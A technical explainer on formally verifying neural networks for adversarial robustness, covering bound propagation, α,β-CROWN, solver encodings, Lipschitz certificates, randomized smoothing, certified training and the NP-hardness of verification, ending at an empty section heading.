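# The limits of formal verification for deep neural networks, and why robustness is hard to certify in non-differentiable environments

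## What does it mean to formally verify a neural network?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it gives acceptable outputs for every input in a stated set. Engineers had long applied such methods to hardware, security protocols and ordinary software. Much of the interest in applying them to neural networks goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer after changes to the pixels too small to see, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Such failures matter most where networks steer vehicles, advise pilots or read medical images. Since 2020, an annual contest called VNN-COMP has compared the leading verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a network.

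Proofs now exist for many small and moderate-sized neural networks. They are far harder to obtain when a network acts in an environment that responds abruptly and that nobody has equations for, such as when it controls a robot hand that strikes an object. The value of a proof in such an environment depends on what it covers, and people use the word "verified" to mean several different things.

### A network as a function

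A feed-forward network uses a series of layers to turn one list of numbers (such as the brightness values of an image) into another (such as a score for each possible label). Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple non-linear function. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and constants, and after that the network is a fixed function.

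Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contain two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which a line of algebra shows is the larger of x₁ and x₂ for all inputs. The second has the same layout but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it appears to compute the maximum with a small error.

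Suppose a user needs the network's output to stay within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The network meets this requirement on the pairs (3, 2) and (4, 9) but fails on (10, 0), where it outputs 10.853. The requirement does hold for every pair in this range whose second input, x₂, is at least as large as the first, x₁. A short proof establishes this for all of these infinitely many pairs without running the network on any of them. For all such pairs, one of the three units outputs zero and the other two pass their sums on unchanged, so the network reduces to 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07. The error is then 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂, which stays between −0.006 and 0.07.

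Larger verification problems have the same three parts: a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a condition on the outputs. The input set and the output condition together form the specification, and finding a good one is often difficult. Nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig notes that with such a definition the network would probably be unnecessary. Other requirements are easier to state, such as that a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network should give the same labels as the large one it replaces. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft from five measurements, such as distance and speed. One of its properties is that the output must never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

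### The robustness problem

Researchers study robustness to small input changes more than any other property. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change the network's answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification of a traffic light from red to green.

To state the problem, take an input x\* with label y. Define the margin f(x) as the score for y minus the highest score for any other label. As long as the margin is positive, the network answers y. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the robustness problem as the task of proving

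for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0,

where D is a set of inputs around x\*. (Other authors require f(x) > 0, which excludes ties.) Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, treat the same question as a search for a minimum: find the smallest margin anywhere in D and look at its sign.

D is usually a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of x\*. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each value may change independently by up to ε. Under ℓ2, the Euclidean distance may be at most ε, and under ℓ1, the absolute changes may sum to at most ε. With two inputs, these balls are a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively. The choice of norm matters because the traffic-light image with the green pixel has a large change in one place, so it lies outside any small ℓ∞ ball around the original.

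A proof for one photograph covers only the neighbourhood of that photograph. If y in the formula is the network's own answer at x\*, as in the formulation by Szász and colleagues, robustness means only that the answer stays the same throughout the ball, so a classifier that consistently misreads a stop sign there still counts as robust. Many benchmarks therefore take y to be the correct label.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

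Testing cannot cover every input in the ball, because each test checks only one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each may go up or down by one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the ball contains up to 3³⁰⁷² distinct images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. If the values are treated as real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many inputs.

An attack is a more purposeful kind of test. It starts at a point in D and changes the input step by step to reduce the margin, then starts again from another point. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the statement "for all x in D the property holds" is false exactly when some x in D violates it. One such counterexample refutes the property, but a search that finds none leaves open whether the property holds.

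In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid counterexamples in neural networks and showed that strong attacks can miss them. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer, by a very slight margin, at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked each network with a standard gradient-based method, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. Both attacks missed 206 of the planted counterexamples, even though the networks had only 10 to 75 inputs, far fewer than any photograph has. In the two networks where the team measured it, the hidden points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the boundary of the correct region, which explains why the attacks missed them. Because the counterexamples were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces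 them, but it does show that even a very heavy attack can't prove a network robust by finding nothing.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that no input in D violates the condition. "Refuted" should come with a counterexample. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if it proves every true property given enough time.

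Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. An attack that reports "proved" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it always reports "proved" when the property is true. It is also unsound, because it would miss the hidden counterexamples above and report "proved" anyway. Many practical verifiers give up completeness. They compute limits that the output cannot exceed, and return "unknown" if those limits are too loose to settle the question, even though the property may well be true.

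*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest contest, whose main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 and refuted 1,182, which left 209 without an accepted answer. A deliberately minimal entry, SuperSimple, ran a standard attack and then one of the less computationally demanding methods for bounding outputs. It refuted 1,007 problems, almost as many as the winner, but proved only 544. Simple attacks therefore find most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs need more sophisticated methods. Participants proposed and voted for the problems, so these figures don't estimate how often verification would succeed on a randomly chosen network.

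The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, which reflects how serious a single false "proved" is. Such errors occur even with sound algorithms, because an implementation can be faulty. Zhou and colleagues found that on one of their networks, both α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, could report all nine planted cases as proved. The cause was a shared library that treated every averaging layer as if its window moved by exactly the window's width. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

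When a verifier succeeds on a robustness problem, it produces a certificate, which is a checked statement that no input in D changes the answer. Some certificates are certain, while others have a stated probability of error, e.g. one in a thousand, because the method relies on random sampling. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but proofs are harder to check. A few verifiers, including Marabou, can output their proofs in a form that a smaller, simpler program can check, and the contest's organisers would eventually like to require this of all entrants.

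### Network, program and closed loop

So far, "the network" has meant a mathematical function on real numbers. A claim to have verified a network may be about this function, the program that implements it, or the network together with its environment, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The running program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the order of operations can change a result. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the mathematical function can be unsound for the program that implements it. Some researchers therefore try to verify the program itself, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025),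 but most well-known verifiers do not.

A network's environment matters whenever the network's output affects its later inputs. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) distinguishes errors whose harm is immediate from errors that also affect what happens later. A wrong label on a photograph doesn't change the next photograph, but a wrong steering command moves the vehicle, so the network receives inputs it would otherwise never have met. Engineers call a network and environment that run together a closed loop. Proving the ACAS Xu property, that the output is never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft dead ahead, covers only single decisions. Whether the two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they fly, how quickly the pilots respond and what the other aircraft does, none of which appears in the network's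 weights.

### Slopes, kinks and jumps

Four notions from calculus will be needed to say what makes some environments so resistant to proof.

The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes, one for each input. A walker in thick fog can find the valley by feeling which way the ground tilts. Attacks on networks work the same way, reducing the margin by following its gradient downward.

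A function is differentiable where it has a single well-defined slope in each input direction. A smoothly curved playground slide has one at every point, but the ridge of a roof does not, because the slopes on its two sides differ.

A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input produce changes in the output as small as one likes. A dimmer changes a lamp's brightness continuously, while an ordinary light switch makes it jump between off and on.

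The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input, so |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if a car never exceeds 30 metres per second, its position as a function of time has a Lipschitz constant of at most 30, so it can move at most 60 metres in two seconds. A function that jumps has no finite L.

The Lipschitz constant is the most useful of these for verification, because it turns finitely many checks into a proof about infinitely many inputs. If the margin at x\* is 2 and L is 10, the margin cannot fall below zero for any input within a distance of 0.2. A larger set can be covered with sample points chosen so that every input lies within some distance r of one of them. If the margin at each sample point is at least L times r, it stays at or above zero across the whole set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang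 describe methods that build on this reduction to a finite problem. With ten values per input, it takes 100,000 points for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour image. It also needs a value for L that is known to be large enough, because otherwise the margin could fall below zero between the samples.

A verifier can work with functions that lack a derivative at some points, such as ReLU, whose slope is 0 to the left of zero, 1 to the right, and undefined at zero. A ReLU network has creases throughout its input space, like the one in the maximum function above along the line x₁ = x₂. Yet ReLU is continuous with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and multiplying the largest magnification of each layer gives a finite, though often very loose, L for the whole network. A verifier can also describe the kink exactly, as two cases: either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output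 is z. Bollig uses this translation to show that an algorithm can in principle decide any property of a ReLU network that linear arithmetic can express.

Even a jump in a function does not rule out verification if the function has an explicit formula. One set of problems in the 2026 contest consists of traffic-sign classifiers built on the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The sign function has no finite Lipschitz constant, but a verifier can split it into two cases too, because the formula shows where the jump is and gives the value on either side.

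## How does a verifier prove that no allowed input changes the answer?

A verifier usually needs only a lower bound on the smallest margin in the input set D, not its exact value. A lower bound is any number that provably lies at or below every margin in D, so a positive one proves that no input in D changes the answer. With a negative bound, an input that changes the answer may or may not exist, and the verifier has to tighten the bound or look for a counterexample.

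A function with one input is enough to show how the main methods differ:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1.

Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so the two terms cancel and h(x) is always 0. If a classifier's margin is h(x) + 0.1, the margin is always 0.1, and a proof of robustness must show that h(x) stays above −0.1. A person sees at once that it does, but a verifier applies general rules that must work for any network, and most of those rules don't account for the cancellation.

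### Interval bounds

The simplest rule is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. In h, the sum entering the first ReLU lies in [−1, 1] and the sum entering the second lies in [−2, 2]. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the endpoints gives output intervals of [0, 1] and [0, 2]. Since h is the first output minus half the second, its lower bound is 0 − ½·2 = −1 and its upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1. This interval is too wide to prove that h stays above −0.1.

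*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each interval by its centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Doing this for every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

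The bound of −1 is loose because it combines two situations that cannot both happen. The first ReLU outputs 0 only if x is at most 0, while the second outputs 2 only if x is 1. Intervals record the range of each unit but not that both units depend on the same x, and this information is lost again at every layer. Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss at the last layer by subtracting one score's weights from the other's before computing that layer's bounds. For example, if the scores are a + 1 and a, with a between 0 and 1, bounding them separately allows a margin of 0, while subtracting first shows that the margin is always 1.

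### Linear bounds and the triangle

A verifier can keep track of x by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. Let z be the sum entering a ReLU, a its output, and l and u known limits with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, the unit simply passes z on, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Such units are called stable, and they need no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and three inequalities enclose its bent graph in a triangle:

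a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow the two arms of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line that joins their far ends.

For the first unit of h, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and for the second it is x + 1. At x = 0 both units output 0, but the triangles allow the first to output anything up to 0.5 and the second anything up to 1. The difference a₁ − ½a₂ can then lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. No other x in the range gives a more extreme value, so the relaxation bounds h within [−0.5, 0.5]. This is half as wide as the interval result, but it still doesn't prove the property.

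Finding the smallest margin that all the triangles allow is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear. Solving one is slow for a large network. CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, avoids the solver by replacing the two lower sides of each triangle with a single line, a ≥ αz, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output. To bound h from below:

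1. Start with h = a₁ − ½a₂.
2. Replace a₁, which has a positive coefficient, with its lower line αx. Replace a₂, which has a negative coefficient, with its upper line x + 1.
3. Collect the terms: h ≥ (α − ½)x − ½.
4. Take the minimum over x from −1 to 1, which is −½ − |α − ½|.

With α = ½ the bound is −0.5, the same as the linear program gives. With α = 0 or α = 1 it is −1, no better than intervals. In a deeper network, the procedure repeats the replacement at each ReLU layer and substitutes the weights of each linear layer until only the network's inputs remain. It needs l and u for every unit beforehand, and can find them by treating each unit in turn as the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. Both go through the network from output to input with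 a similar amount of computation, but this procedure carries bounding lines instead of slopes.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can improve α by gradient ascent and stop at any point without risking a false proof. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that the best choice of slopes recovers the full result of the linear program as long as l and u stay fixed. The verifier uses the gradient of the bound with respect to α, whereas an attack follows the gradient of the margin with respect to the input.

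A worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows how linear bounds improve on intervals in a network with two inputs, both between −1 and 1. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a unit in the next layer adds the first to three times the second. The true maximum of that sum is 6. Intervals give an upper bound of 8, and linear bounds lower it to 7.

According to the survey by Li and colleagues, no method in this family can give tighter bounds than the linear program over the triangles while it relaxes each ReLU separately. This limit is known as the convex barrier. Some verifiers exceed it by describing several units jointly. A joint description of the two units in h would include the fact that a₂ is always twice a₁, and would give exactly 0. However, the number of constraints in the tightest joint description can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the units.

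The same approach works for any operation that straight lines can enclose. For instance, if x and y are both between 0 and 1, their product xy is at least x + y − 1 and at most x. The tutorial by Li and colleagues lists such bounds for division, sine, softmax and many other operations, so α,β-CROWN can handle a formula that combines a network with the equations of a physical system. However, α,β-CROWN needs a formula for every step, because the formula determines which lines to draw.

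### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose over the whole input set, a verifier can divide the set and bound each part separately. Suppose it splits h's input range at x = 0. Between −1 and 0, both ReLUs output zero, so h is 0. Between 0 and 1, both pass their sums on unchanged, and the linear method computes x − ½·2x = 0. The bound is 0 on both parts, which proves that h stays above −0.1.

The same split does not improve the interval bound. Between 0 and 1, intervals still allow the first ReLU to output 0 while the second outputs 2, so the bound remains −1. On a piece of width w in the positive half, the interval bound is −w, so raising it above −0.1 takes more than ten pieces. A tighter bounding method can therefore require far fewer splits.

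Branch and bound automates this process. The verifier keeps a list of unfinished parts, takes one, and computes a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, that part is done. Otherwise the verifier splits it in two and puts both halves on the list. The property holds everywhere if the list becomes empty, and it is false if the verifier finds a counterexample along the way.

One option is to split the range of an input. The tutorial recommends choosing the input with the largest product of the width of its range and the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, since that input contributes most to the spread of the bound. Splitting works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but becomes unmanageable for the thousands of values in an image, as does a grid of sample points.

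Verifiers therefore often split unstable units instead, with z ≥ 0 in one part and z < 0 in the other, so that the unit is linear in each part. A network has finitely many units, so after enough splits every part is entirely linear and its bound is exact, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Splitting inputs doesn't guarantee an exact bound after finitely many splits. If the range of h ran from −1 to 2 and the verifier always cut pieces in half, no cut would fall exactly at 0. The bound would approach 0 without reaching it, which is enough to prove h > −0.1 but not h ≥ 0.

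Splitting units makes bound propagation harder, because the condition z ≥ 0 applies to a sum inside the network, and the inputs that satisfy it no longer form a simple box. Suppose the verifier splits only the first unit of h and examines the case x ≥ 0, while the second unit keeps its old triangle. The first unit now outputs x, so the lower bound is x − ½(x + 1) = ½x − ½. If the verifier ignores the condition and minimizes over the full range, it gets −1 at x = −1, which is outside this case.

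Wang and colleagues solved this by bringing the condition into the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βx never raises the expression, so ½x − ½ − βx is still a valid lower bound. Its minimum over the full range of x is −½ − |½ − β|, which is −0.5 when β = ½, instead of −1. Splitting the second unit as well gives a bound of 0. In this small example the verifier could have restricted x directly, but for a unit deep in a network z is a complicated function of the inputs, and the multiplier works there too.

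As with α, every allowed β gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune both together. The verifier can also use the multipliers to discard cases that cannot occur, because if several splits contradict one another, the bound can rise without limit as the multipliers grow. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with plain CROWN cannot do this, so it is not complete without extra checks.

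These two adjustable quantities give α,β-CROWN its name. According to the tutorial, it usually begins with an attack that looks for a counterexample. If that fails, the verifier makes one pass of bound propagation over the whole input set, which settles many easy problems. If the problem is still unsolved, it starts branch and bound, processing up to tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers explain that the version that won the 2026 contest also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of values. It also splits non-linear functions other than ReLU and can call an exact solver for smaller networks.

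### Exact encodings for general solvers

Such solvers predate neural network verification. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and that is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

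If s = 0, these constraints force a to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If s = 1, they force a to equal z and z to be at least 0.

For h, the encoding has two such variables, and the solver finds that the minimum of a₁ − ½a₂ is 0. Tjeng and colleagues note that if s could also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle again. At x = 0, for example, the second unit could output 1 with s = ½, and the bound would return to −0.5. Solvers typically start with this relaxed problem and then branch on the values of s, so they too use a form of branch and bound.

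Stable units need no such variable, so tighter values of l and u can reduce the number of variables. Tjeng and colleagues first compute intervals for every unit, then run a slower linear program only for those that still appear unstable. They also drop any label whose score can never be the highest. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network, bound propagation shows that one of the four ReLUs is stable, so the encoding needs three whole-number variables.

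An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The verifier uses it to search for a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved. Each ReLU becomes an "or" between its two linear cases, and splitting every "or" at the start would produce 2ⁿ cases for n unstable units. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe how Reluplex, an early solver designed for neural networks, postpones the splitting. It lets values break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only after repeated repairs have failed.

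For h, the solver would look for a point where h ≤ −0.1. It might start from x = 0, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.2, which satisfies the linear constraints but violates the second ReLU. Correcting a₂ to 0 makes h equal 0, so the point is no longer a counterexample. After several such attempts, the solver splits the unit and eventually finds that no case has a solution.

Exact methods can settle cases where attacks find no counterexample and loose bounds are inconclusive. Gowal and colleagues give the example of an image of a handwritten eight in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). An attack with 200 steps and ten restarts found no counterexample, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two. In the worst case, the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

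### A single number for the whole network

At the other extreme, a verifier can ignore individual units and use only a Lipschitz constant, L. Under the ℓ2 norm, each layer magnifies a change in its input by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, so multiplying these norms gives L for a ReLU network.

In h, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, 2x), which increases its length by a factor of √5. The output weights, 1 and −½, magnify by a factor of at most √1.25. The product is 2.5, so the bound on h across the range is ±2.5. This is even looser than the interval bound, although the true Lipschitz constant of h is 0. The calculation assumes that every layer magnifies as much as it can, in the same direction, so it does not account for the two units cancelling.

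Once L is known, each certificate needs only one run of the network and a comparison. If L applies to each score separately, the margin must exceed 2εL, because the score of the current label can fall by εL while another rises by the same amount.

For ordinary networks L is usually far too large to certify anything useful, so researchers design layers that have a small constant from the start. The survey describes orthogonal layers, which do not lengthen any vector, and a unit with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. This unit outputs ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest difference between its inputs x and stored values w, plus a constant b. Some networks also give no label to inputs near the boundary between two labels. This makes it possible to guarantee, for all inputs at once, that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different labels, though one may receive no label. Cullen,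 Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that Lipschitz certificates can be ten times as fast as randomized smoothing, but that they support fewer kinds of network and often cover a smaller radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the original classifier, and no access to its weights either. It builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. To classify x, g considers many copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change to x with an ℓ2 length below

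R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

pA is the probability that f returns the most common label on a noisy copy of the input, and pB is the probability that it returns the second most common label. The function Φ(t) gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 about 99% of the time.

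If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An image at the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spreading a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them changes each value by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than a single step of brightness (1/255). An attacker can also concentrate the change on one value, and a length of 1 is enough to take that value from black to full brightness.

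The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. It uses only one fact about f, that it returns A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, but for a small δ the old and new distributions largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers with the same pA, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With that boundary, the share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Any other f with the same pA keeps at least that share, so A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which matches the formula for R when pB = 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without further knowledge of f.

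The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may even be discontinuous. For example, if f returns A for x ≥ 0 and B for x < 0, it is a step function with no finite Lipschitz constant. The share of noisy copies of x labelled A is Φ(x/σ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives x/σ, a straight line with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Cohen and colleagues point to later work showing that this constant holds after smoothing for any base classifier. The noise therefore provides the Lipschitz bound that the other approach has to derive from the weights.

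The certificate covers only g. The base classifier f may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g and run f on many noisy copies of the input for each decision. No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. For pB they used 1 minus this bound. For each input, the procedure therefore had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which g was not robust.

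Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the best lower limit for pA at this confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that returned the same label for every input would get no larger certificate. Everyday predictions use fewer samples, and the procedure returns no label when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can sometimes cause this by pushing the vote close to a tie.

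Increasing σ raises the largest radius that can be certified but destroys more of the image, so accuracy falls. The type of noise determines which norm the certificate covers. Gaussian noise suits ℓ2, while the survey reports that uniform noise works well for ℓ1. Cullen and colleagues stress that the method only changes what happens before the input layer and after the output layer, so it applies to almost any classifier. Researchers have since adapted it to systems that choose actions.

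### Putting the bounds into training

Most networks trained only for accuracy are hard to certify. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which an attack finds a harmful change to each training example and the network learns from the result. But the attack may miss the worst change, so the loss it produces can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead computes the loss from the verifier's bounds, which makes it at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

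Gowal and colleagues compute interval bounds on all scores for each training image. They then construct the most pessimistic result, in which the correct label has its lowest possible score and every other label has its highest. The training loss is

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the pessimistic scores).

Both terms have usable gradients with respect to the weights, because the bounds consist of the same simple operations as the network. The team started with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowered κ to ½ and raised ε to its target, because demanding full robustness from the start made training unstable.

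The network h shows why this helps. Its two units contribute nothing to the output but widen the interval bound to [−1, 1]. Shrinking the weights of both units together reduces the pessimistic loss without changing any answer. Training therefore discourages computations that the verifier can bound only loosely. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds, which are very loose for ordinary networks, became quite tight for networks trained this way.

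Tighter bounds do not necessarily make better training targets. According to the survey, training with intervals, the loosest of the common relaxations, gives almost the highest certified robustness. There is no settled explanation, but one conjecture is that tighter relaxations make the loss change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder for gradient descent to reduce the loss.

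Other verification methods have their own forms of training. For exact solvers, a penalty can discourage unstable units, which leaves fewer cases to examine. For Lipschitz certificates, the loss uses scores shifted against the correct label by εL. Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same Gaussian noise that smoothing uses. *Denoised smoothing* instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes this as the practical way to avoid training a new model from scratch. In all these cases, a verifier still has to check the trained network before it is certified.

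### What each method needs and guarantees

In the table, "known operations" means that the verifier has a formula for every step of the calculation.

| Method | Weights and known operations | Gradients | Samples | Guarantee when it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Both, with a computable range for each operation | Not needed | Not needed | Certain for the chosen input set; often returns "unknown" |
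| Linear bound propagation | Both, with bounding lines for each operation | Optional, to tune α | Not needed | Certain; usually tighter than intervals, but may return "unknown" |
| Branch and bound, as in α,β-CROWN | Both, with a way to split inputs or units | Optional, to tune α and β | Not needed | Certain; complete for ReLU networks when it splits units and has enough time |
| Mixed-integer or SMT solver | Both, with operations that the solver can encode exactly | Not needed | Not needed | Certain; complete for ReLU networks given enough time |
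| Global Lipschitz bound | Both, with a finite constant for every layer | Not needed | Not needed | Certain within a radius that depends on the margin; usually ℓ2 |
| Randomized smoothing | Neither | Not needed | Many answers from the base classifier on noisy copies of each input | Covers the smoothed classifier only, usually within an ℓ2 radius, with a stated confidence |
| Certified training with bounds | Both | Needed, to adjust the weights | Training examples | None by itself; makes a later proof easier |

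## How large a network can be verified, and why does the cost grow so fast?

Before 2017, neural network verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Some of those early runs took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each, and four tools proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). But the winning tool failed to settle 77 of 200 questions about two networks with only about 70,000 parameters.

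Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation verification takes. The number of cases matters more. Each unstable ReLU has two cases, so 300 of them can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good verifiers skip nearly all of these, but there are strong reasons to think that no verifier can do so for every network.

### How a formula becomes a network

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is quick to check given the evidence. Whether a network has a counterexample is such a question, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates quickly into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would be a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe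 no such method exists.

The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. In a common version, the formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true. Turning any such formula into a network is enough to show that verification is just as hard.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way to do this. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "A or B or not C", let p = x_A, q = x_B and r = 1 − x_C. Four ReLUs then compute

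2·ReLU(p − ½) + 2·ReLU(q − ½) + 2·ReLU(r − ½) − ReLU(p + q + r − 1).

(Soltanalian divides this by three, which keeps every weight between −1 and 1.)

Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and k of the clause's three parts are true. The first three terms add up to k, and the last one subtracts k − 1 if k is at least 1. The result is 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. The network adds the results for all m clauses, so its output is the number of true clauses.

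The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but this doesn't raise the largest possible output. If p, q and r are all ½, for example, the clause contributes −½, which is less than a false clause contributes. Soltanalian proved that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the total output. The largest possible output is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be true at once, and proving that the output always stays below m is the same as proving that the formula has no solution. The translation is quick because it needs only four ReLUs per clause, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve satisfiability fast.

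Even approximate answers can be hard to compute. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most 90% can. Estimating the largest output of these networks to within 5% would be enough to tell the two kinds of formula apart, so it is NP-hard too. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* reports that finding the largest safe radius around an input is also NP-hard, even to within a constant factor.

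### What this implies for trained networks

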